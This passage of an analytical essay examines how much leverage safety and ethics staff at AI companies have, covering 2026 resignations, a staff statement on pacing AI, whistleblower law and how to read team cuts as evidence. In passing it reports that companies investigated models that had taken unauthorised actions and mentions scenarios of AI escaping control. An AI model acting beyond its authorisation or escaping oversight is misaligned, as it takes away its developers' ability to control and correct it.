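2. They would create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They would let current and former staff raise concerns publicly, as long as those people protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

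OpenAI had largely granted the first request before the letter came out. It responded to the second by saying that it already had an anonymous hotline, and it later published a policy on raising concerns. In October 2024 Anthropic added to its Responsible Scaling Policy a promise that staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously and that it would not use non-disparagement terms to discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly. Neither company gave staff an anonymous route to an independent expert body.

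No leading company seems to have accepted the fourth request. Companies can reasonably object that each employee would decide for herself when the other channels had failed, and might publish something that helps an attacker. But without that protection, a former employee with confidential evidence can say publicly that she is worried but can't show why. More than two years later, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in 2026 were still asking it to reaffirm that staff could raise concerns outside the company.

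### What the resignations of 2026 achieved

Leaving can be expensive even if the company doesn't threaten an employee's vested equity. Employees lose any equity that hasn't vested, and in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports possible valuations of nearly $2 trillion for Anthropic and more than $1 trillion for OpenAI. A former employee who still holds shares may also lose money if her criticism persuades investors.

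Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026. HeraldNet quotes him as saying he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He planned to move to England and study poetry. He didn't name a decision that Anthropic could reverse, so it is hard to say what would have counted as success.

Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, quit the same day over a much more specific issue, advertising in ChatGPT. Users had told the chatbot about their fears and illnesses without expecting anyone to sell advertisements beside the answers. OpenAI promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing what ChatGPT wrote. Hitzig didn't accuse it of breaking that promise, but she warned in the *New York Times* that advertising would create "strong incentives to override its own rules" (Tech Brew, 2026). She suggested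 alternatives, such as charging businesses more to fund free access, or giving an independent body binding power over the use of people's data. OpenAI doesn't appear to have adopted either. Losing one researcher was a small loss compared with the new revenue it had to protect.

A month later Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's work with the Pentagon, as Goldman (2026) reports in *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons*. Like Hitzig, she objected to a commercial decision the company had already made, and nobody has shown that her departure changed it.

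David Robinson's resignation in October drew more attention. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, longer than most of his colleagues, and led its work on transparency about safety. In his essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error", an approach he thought too dangerous now that its models were so capable. He called for nuclear-style rigour, which *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) describes as several layers of safeguards, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He added that AI companies "don't know how – but other people do", which suggests the companies could start by hiring some of those people.

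OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing, improving live monitoring of its models and working more with outside testers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (2026). These measures resemble the layers Robinson wanted, but OpenAI had already promised more monitoring in August and more access for outsiders in September, so his essay can't have caused those promises. The company had also shelved the launch of a version of Astra that week because the model failed its safety tests. This doesn't fit well with Robinson's description of a company sprinting from launch to launch, though one shelved launch doesn't refute it.

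A resignation can be informative even if the company does nothing. Matias (2026), who knows Robinson, called him principled and pragmatic, and wrote that people should take notice when someone like that finds a problem "too endemic to solve from the inside". Robinson had worked on 12 launches, so he was willing to put up with some imperfection. But he blamed OpenAI's culture, and a company can answer that kind of complaint with a list of improvements even if the culture hasn't changed.

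The table compares what each person wanted with what followed. It includes Jacob Coxon, who researched model training for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before resigning in September.

| Person | Main complaint or request | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | Freedom to criticise the company | End of the threat to vested equity |
| Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Pressure on people's values, with no specific demand | None |
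| Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Alternatives to advertising, or independent control of data | None |
| Kalinowski, OpenAI, March 2026 | More care over surveillance and autonomous weapons | None |
| Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | An end to the race, and pressure from other employees | Public support from two colleagues |
| Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | Safeguards like those of nuclear plants | A list of measures, some of them already promised |

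Unusually, Coxon's resignation made it easier for people who stayed to speak, since journalists were already asking whether his claims were true. Evan Hubinger agreed with him publicly and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that senior employees were more worried than junior ones, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. Neither is known to have suffered for speaking.

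Publicity doesn't necessarily persuade people, though. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport describes a "tsunami of media attention" after the Anthropic employees spoke out, but argues that nobody knows how to build the superintelligence they fear. Readers who agree with him may take the warnings as a reason to ignore safety researchers. Former employees who can't publish their evidence have trouble answering such doubts.

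Some advocates gain influence in other ways. Kokotajlo later led the group that wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI could escape human control. JD Vance, the US vice president, said in 2025 that he had read it. Kokotajlo could hardly have published it while working at OpenAI, but getting a politician to read a forecast is much weaker influence than changing what a company does.

### Does a letter that leaders endorse show employee leverage?

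Employees can also go public together without resigning. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 people who worked at leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its website later listed 1,171 signatories, and by September Nolan put the number above 1,300. The OpenAI employees who petitioned for pacing that summer were probably among them.

The signers were worried that AI would soon automate AI research and that progress would then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These might include a way for countries to check that a rival had stopped a training run. The signers wanted governments and companies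 to be able to slow down later, but as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, they did not ask anyone to do so yet.

The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI. Meta AI's chief scientist and Google's vice president for AI safety also signed. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies.

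The statement is poor evidence of employee leverage, because many leaders seem to have agreed with it already. They also gave up very little by signing. Unlike the Google petition for Timnit Gebru, the statement was a request to the government rather than to the signers' own executives, and any limit that followed would also bind competitors.

But employees may have had influence that the list of names doesn't show. If they wrote the statement and talked reluctant executives into signing it, they changed what those executives said in public. An executive who has signed will also find it more awkward to lobby against a treaty on pacing later. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement would create common knowledge about the possible need to coordinate. Each laboratory would know that the others were worried too, and that they all knew this.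 A company is more likely to accept a limit if it expects its rivals to do the same. Drafts of the statement, and the dates each leader first saw it, would help show who persuaded whom.

The statement's effects are also hard to trace. Nolan links the pauses in training at OpenAI and Anthropic partly to the letter, but both companies were also investigating models that had taken unauthorised actions. By October Amodei had called for the industry to slow down and Altman had backed the plan. Amodei had signed the statement in July, so employees can't be solely responsible for his views. As of early December 2026, the US government doesn't appear to have announced the international effort the signers asked for.

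Schulman also wanted laboratories to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved. That would be a better test of leverage, because a company would have to spend money and accept a limit before anyone forced it to.

### What the law protects

The signers of the "Right to Warn" letter had complained that whistleblowers had weak legal protection. California has since strengthened that protection with SB 53, a law on advanced AI whose whistleblower rules took effect on 1 January 2026. The rules apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold meant to capture the largest models.

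The law protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also involve certain kinds of harm, such as help with making biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must provide an anonymous reporting channel and tell the employee who made the report each month what they are doing about it.

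If the employee sues for retaliation, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This helps the employee when the company has nearly all the evidence, as OpenAI did in the 2024 and 2026 firings.

The table compares SB 53 with the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, and with the European Union's rules.

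| | California's SB 53 | Federal bill | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Apparently not passed | In force for breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 |
| Who it covers | Employees who work on critical safety risks | Employees and contractors | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants |
| What they can report | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of federal law, security flaws and serious dangers to the public | Breaches of the AI Act |
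| Whom they can tell | Certain managers and colleagues, the state attorney general and federal authorities | Managers, regulators and Congress | Their employer, authorities and, in some conditions, the public |

SB 53 would have done little for most of the people discussed here, even if it had been in force in time. Hitzig's worry about advertising has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Shane Jones wrote to a state attorney general, but about violent and sexualised pictures, and his job at Microsoft didn't include testing for catastrophic risks. Tomek Korbak worked on severe risks but says he was fired over what he told METR, and the law doesn't protect confidential disclosures to an outside evaluator or a journalist. A company could probably still ask a departing employee not to criticise it in public, as long as she remained free to go to the authorities.

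California's older whistleblower law fills part of the gap by protecting employees in general who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or to certain people inside the company. But a practice can be harmful and legal, which is the situation the "Right to Warn" signers described. The federal bill would cover more of these cases by including serious dangers to public safety that no specific law prohibits. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

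The European Union has the strongest protections for public disclosure. A worker can go to the press if she first reported a breach to the authorities and they didn't take suitable action in time, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. The European Commission's AI Office also accepts anonymous reports. Someone in San Francisco could send one, but European law may not help her much if her American employer finds out and fires her.

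If OpenAI and Anthropic listed on the stock market, their employees would gain further legal protection, because US law shields employees of any listed company who report suspected fraud against shareholders. As Nolan notes, both companies must describe their risks to investors before they sell shares. An employee who knows that the company lied to investors about its safety testing could then report the lie as fraud, even if the model never hurts anyone.

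### Does resigning remove the people most likely to object?

Suppose five people review a model, and its release is delayed only if at least three of them object. Three are worried enough to object. If one of those three resigns in protest and the company replaces her with someone less worried, the model is released on time.

Departures may have weakened OpenAI's safety teams in 2024. Mowshowitz lists seven safety researchers who left within about six months, including Sutskever, Leike and Kokotajlo. OpenAI had fired two of the seven. The researchers who remained had fewer senior colleagues to argue for them.

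People who leave may keep working on safety. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic and that Lilian Weng, who had led safety work, joined Thinking Machines. Leike works at Anthropic too. Losing such people to a rival hurts a company, and fear of this may make it treat the rest better. But a researcher who moves to a rival may find the same pressures there, as Coxon did after leaving OpenAI.

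How much a resignation harms safety efforts depends on what the person could do by staying. Someone who can stop a training run should be very reluctant to leave, because a magazine essay is a poor substitute for that power. OpenAI's testers could produce the findings that contributed to its pause in August 2026 only because they still worked there. Leike gave up much less by leaving, because he had already failed to get more compute from inside. But in the parting message that Goldman and Kahn quote, he told the colleagues who stayed that he believed they could change OpenAI's culture and that he was counting on them.

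A threat to resign may be more useful than a resignation, since the company can still act to keep the employee. Once she has left, the company has little left to lose except through what she says. A group could threaten to resign if a clear condition is met, such as the release of a model that has failed a safety test. Enough people signed *Pacing the Frontier* to make such a threat but, like the Google petitioners, they didn't commit to leaving.

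## How much can a firing or a disbanded team tell us about leverage?

When a company fires an internal advocate or closes a team, it shows that they couldn't protect themselves. It is weaker evidence that they couldn't change what the company did, since a team can win an argument about a product and still be cut in the next round of layoffs, as Twitter's ethics team was. How much weaker depends on why companies make such cuts.

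### Six explanations for a cut

A company may cut a team because it is too weak to resist. The company may also want to save money, avoid paying two groups for the same work, punish misconduct or end a personal conflict. Leaders may even want a team gone because it was so effective. Under each explanation, we would expect different events in the months before and after the cut.

| Explanation | When the cut comes | Requests before the cut | What follows |
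|---|---|---|---|
| Weak leverage | Often when a product is urgent | Managers refuse most of the costly ones | Nobody takes over the work, or the new owners can't delay anything |
| General cost-cutting | During company-wide layoffs | No particular pattern | Other teams shrink about as much |
| Duplicated work | After another group starts doing the same job | Managers grant them or pass them to the other group | The other group makes similar requests and wins about as often |
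| Misconduct | Soon after the company finds a violation | No particular pattern | The company replaces the person and keeps the work going |
| Personal conflict | After a quarrel or a change of manager | One manager refuses what others would grant | A successor gets similar requests accepted |
| Too much success | Soon after an expensive victory | Managers granted some costly ones | The company loosens the rules that the team relied on |

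Even when a company needs to save money, somebody has to choose which teams to cut, and a team with a powerful sponsor will probably survive. Cost-cutting therefore fully explains the loss of a team only when other teams are cut about as deeply, and at Twitter they were not.

When a personal conflict is partly about the work, it is hard to tell whether a firing resulted from the conflict or from weak leverage. For example, a colleague who shared Timnit Gebru's opinion of large language models but had not fought with Google's leaders over diversity might have kept her job.

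A company may cut a team because the team was too successful, since it has little reason to remove a critic it can safely ignore. This possibility deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the cut would then suggest that the team had leverage. The best evidence for this explanation would be that the team had won a dispute, at great expense to the company, shortly before the cut. OpenAI fired three safety researchers soon after its expensive training pause in 2026, but the timing could easily be a coincidence.

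Some cuts may also have more to do with the whole industry than with any one team. *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* tracks jobs in what Donig calls the responsible tech workforce. Roles focused on ethics, such as AI ethicists and algorithmic auditors, fell from 58% of these jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical jobs in compliance grew rapidly. These are shares, so part of the fall comes from growth in the other jobs. Still, a company that closed an ethics team in 2023 may have been doing what its competitors were doing, for reasons that had little to do with that team's record. Ethics teams may also have been weak nearly everywhere, in which case their weakness would explain both the industry's trend and the individual cuts.

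### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much a cut should change somebody's view of a team's leverage. Suppose there are 200 teams, half with weak leverage and half with strong leverage. Companies cut 40 of the weak teams and 20 of the strong ones, so a weak team is twice as likely to be cut. Managers refuse important requests from 80 of the weak teams and 20 of the strong ones, so a weak team is four times as likely to be refused.

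| Group | Weak teams | Strong teams | Chance that a team in this group is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| All teams | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Teams that lose their place | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Teams that lose their place after important refusals | 32 | 4 | 89% |

The calculation is quicker with odds, which start at 1 to 1 that a team is weak. The cut multiplies them by 2 and the refusals multiply them by 4, which gives 8 to 1, or about 89%. The refusals alone would have given 4 to 1, or 80%, so in this example they are better evidence of weakness than the cut is. By the same reasoning, we can probably learn more about the superalignment team's leverage from OpenAI's reported refusals of compute than from the team's closure.

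Multiplying by 2 and then by 4 is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent among weak teams and among strong teams. Among weak teams, managers must refuse those they later cut no more often than those they keep, and the same must hold among strong teams.

This assumption could easily be wrong. A new chief executive might turn down expensive requests and also close teams, including teams that had plenty of influence under her predecessor. Managers who have already decided to close a team may stop granting its requests, and a team whose requests keep being refused may complain so much that managers close it. Suppose that, for reasons like these, managers had refused important requests from 10 of the 20 strong teams they cut, instead of 4. The chance that a team is weak, given that it was both refused an important request and cut, would then be 32 out of 42, or 76%. If managers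 refuse everything that any team asks for in its last few months, refusals from that period add no information and the figure stays at 67%.

The starting numbers matter just as much, and nobody knows the real ones. If companies cut strong teams as often as weak ones, a cut is no evidence either way. If strong teams annoy executives so much that executives cut them twice as often as weak ones, hearing about a cut should lower the chance that the team was weak from 50% to 33%.

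### Victories and defeats that stay private

Half of the 200 imaginary teams are strong, but someone who learns about them only from the news would think far fewer are. If journalists report every cut and nothing else, the reader hears about 60 teams, two-thirds of them weak. If journalists report only the cuts that follow a dispute over an important refusal, the reader hears about 36 teams, almost nine in ten of them weak, and never hears about 96 of the 100 strong teams. This selection effect distorts conclusions about internal advocates in general, even if every article is accurate.

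Internal advocates' victories are easy to miss. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) observe in *Owning Ethics* that "companies rarely speak of products they chose not to launch." They add that companies tend not to address the biases their own researchers find until somebody outside complains.

Even colleagues may not notice when an internal advocate wins. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) includes an interview with a machine-learning researcher whose project was meant to identify people by their faces. He was worried about bias and surveillance, but he told his managers that they didn't have enough staff for such a difficult project. They agreed to build software that only checks whether two pictures show the same person. Anyone reading the project's records would probably conclude that the company had saved money.

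Internal advocates can also lose just as quietly. Another engineer in the same study objected when his boss wanted an app to track where employees were, and suggested switching the tracking off whenever they left the work site. The boss agreed that the company shouldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected his suggestion as too much work.

Many people never object. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a 2024 survey of 421 software developers. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and most said they would turn a blind eye if their job put them in a compromising position. Probably few of these developers were ethics or safety specialists, but specialists could also lose their salaries by objecting.

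The people whose accounts become public are an unusual group. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that over 90% of the whistleblowers it examined were insiders, and roughly 80% of those insiders were mid-level employees or executives. Only 13% of the whistleblowers reported anonymously, and reporting harmed the careers of about half. A junior employee who still needs her job has good reason to keep quiet, so outsiders mostly hear from senior people and those who have already left.

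Former employees can speak more freely, but they don't see what happens after they go, and those who left angry are more likely to contact a journalist than those who left content. Their accounts may not always make companies look worse than they are, though, because people with the most damaging stories may have signed agreements not to tell them.

### What interview studies add

Researchers can partly correct for this by interviewing people who were never in the news. Besides *Owning Ethics* and *It's about power*, two studies are especially useful, one by Ali and colleagues and the other, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, by Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020). Rumman Chowdhury, one of the researchers on the 2020 study, later led Twitter's ethics team.

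| Study | Participants | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 people responsible for ethics, officially or by choice, at companies with over 1,000 employees | Interviews and fieldwork, by 2019 |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 people working on responsible AI at 19 organisations | Interviews in late 2019, then a workshop |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 people, mostly responsible-AI staff | Interviews, and about 40 hours of observation in 2022 |
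| Widder and colleagues | 115 people who build software, at firms of all sizes | Survey in mid-2022, with 21 follow-up interviews |

These studies mostly describe the industry before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they are best read as evidence about that period. They also have their own selection problem, because Rakova and colleagues found participants through referrals, and Widder and colleagues asked for volunteers, who were likely to be people with experiences they wanted to share.

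Nearly everyone Metcalf and colleagues interviewed gave outside pressure as a main reason their job existed. Rakova and colleagues found that most organisations acted only when the press or regulators pushed them, and that some employees used this to their advantage by asking in meetings what would happen if the investigative newsroom ProPublica found out. But insiders sometimes achieved a lot by themselves. In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in a model about to be released, and their results persuaded the company to create a full-time team.

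Interviews with ethics staff support the idea that advocates depend on sponsors. Participants in *Owning Ethics* emphasised commitment from senior leaders. Several people told Rakova and colleagues that their own seniority made coworkers listen to their concerns, while a data scientist who volunteered on the work said that more senior people made the decisions. The employees Ali and colleagues interviewed relied on allies in middle management and a lot of tact. Only a few worked at companies where a mandatory assessment could send a sensitive product to a committee for approval.

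Widder and colleagues give a different account, in which engineers had more power if they were hard to replace, had savings and did not need the job to keep a work visa. One man who worked on hospital software refused to take part in a rushed update that might endanger patients, and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether it needed the update. Some participants found it harder to object when their boss was friendly, which counts against the theory that a good relationship with a senior person always helps.

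The two accounts are compatible because the jobs are different. An ethics specialist usually needs allies because somebody else has to change the product, whereas an engineer can refuse to write the code. Engineers' influence also depended on what they wanted. When one reported a safety problem in software for construction cranes, the company investigated enthusiastically and found a data error. Another, who worked for a payday lender, thought the whole business was wrong but saw no point in raising this with its founders.

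All the studies of ethics staff describe trouble with metrics, the numbers that companies use to judge products and employees. James, an intern whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, had to look for evidence that leaving his company's platform alone would lose the company more money than slowing down how people used it. He never saw evidence that strong. Another participant thought it would have "changed everything" if the chief executive had made ethics one of the company's main targets.

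Researchers disagree about whether more measurement would help. Some people told Rakova and colleagues that misleading metrics were a bigger threat than no metrics. Metcalf and colleagues warn that a checklist can create "the illusion of completion". Ahlawat and colleagues point to research on privacy staff, whose procedures often complied with the rules without protecting consumers much. Widder (2024) argues in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* that model cards and similar tools make AI ethics look legitimate while pushing aside what people know from lived experience. That may help explain why model cards survived at Google after Gebru and Mitchell had gone.

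The evidence about reorganisations comes mostly from Ali and colleagues, whose participants lost contacts and knowledge whenever teams moved. But in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, most participants with official roles liked being able to shape their own jobs as circumstances changed. A flexible organisation probably helps someone starting a programme with her managers' support, and hurts someone who has spent a year getting to know the right engineers.

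Some ethics teams may have had little influence because few of the managers they needed to persuade knew they existed. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers at large technology companies through their own networks. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI or AI ethics team at their company, though six people are far too few for a reliable estimate.

More recent research suggests that companies take the work more seriously but that its main obstacle remains. According to the review by Deng and colleagues, Vaast interviewed 26 people in 2020 and again in 2023, and they thought AI ethics had become more important in the meantime. Documentation now counts towards some employees' performance targets, which has kept them working on it. Yet many studies find that leaders still resist responsible-AI work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Similarly, *Brokering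 Ethics* (Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl, 2025), which looked back at how people had used a data ethics tool, found that much of the responsibility for getting results still fell on individuals.

The newer studies have gaps too. Only three of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed used contextual inquiry, in which researchers study people as they work. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* notes that most research has focused on enthusiasts, although many companies now assign the work to employees who did not ask for it.

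There is even less research on alignment teams. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews from August and September 2025 with current and former researchers at leading AI companies. The questions covered deployment decisions, but the study was mainly about whether AI will automate AI research.

None of these studies compares the influence of teams that companies later cut with that of teams that survived, so the "twice as likely" in the worked example is still a guess.

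### Records that would measure leverage better

A company could measure leverage much more directly by recording what its ethics and safety teams ask for. Each entry would need the date, the request, the likely cost, the manager who decided and the result. It should also state what the product team had planned before hearing the request.

The percentage of requests granted would be misleading by itself. Suppose one team asks for 20 small changes and gets 18 (90%), while another asks for ten large ones and gets three (30%), including a six-week delay. The second team probably has more leverage. Teams also stop asking for things they expect managers to refuse, so reviewers should ask staff privately what they wanted but never requested.

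Counting people who have ever been refused is even less useful. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithmic auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. An auditor who had one recommendation out of 50 go unimplemented counts the same in that figure as one who had all 50 go unimplemented.

For releases, the company should write down the planned date and the planned tests before the safety review starts, then compare them with what happened. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or approve a model too early to meet a deadline. If a team gives in, the model is released on time and no refused request is on record, so comparing dates alone would miss the pressure.

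The records should also cover models that a company uses only internally. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that far less is known about decisions to use these models than about public releases. Some regulators now require companies to explain in their model reports why they went ahead with a deployment. These explanations are useful, but a company can give good reasons for a release without mentioning that its own testers opposed it.

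Budgets are the easiest to check. A company can publish how much compute or money it promised a team, when each part was due, and how much the team received each quarter. For compute, it should also give the type of chip. A record like this would have prevented most of the argument over OpenAI's 20% pledge.

Existing ratings of safety culture rely on much weaker evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Nvidia 75% for its risk culture, citing passages about training and open dialogue in the company's own framework. A company could write those passages and still refuse every request its safety staff make.

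Outside reviewers could collect better evidence. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests anonymous surveys and private interviews, but warns that employees may censor themselves because of confidentiality agreements or because they would gain from a successful launch. Companies may also fear legal liability. As a reasonable compromise, reviewers could read the full records in confidence and publish only totals, such as how many costly requests the company received and how many it granted.

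Reviewers could also assess leverage by looking at problems that outsiders find. Government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States have found safety issues in models before release, and the developers then addressed them. If a company's own staff had already reported the same issue, they had little leverage in that case if managers acted only after a government institute raised it, but some if managers had already agreed to fix it.

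To avoid the selection effect, researchers would have to choose the teams before knowing what happens to them. They could list every ethics and safety team at the largest AI companies on a given day and follow all of them for several years, including the ones that never make the news.
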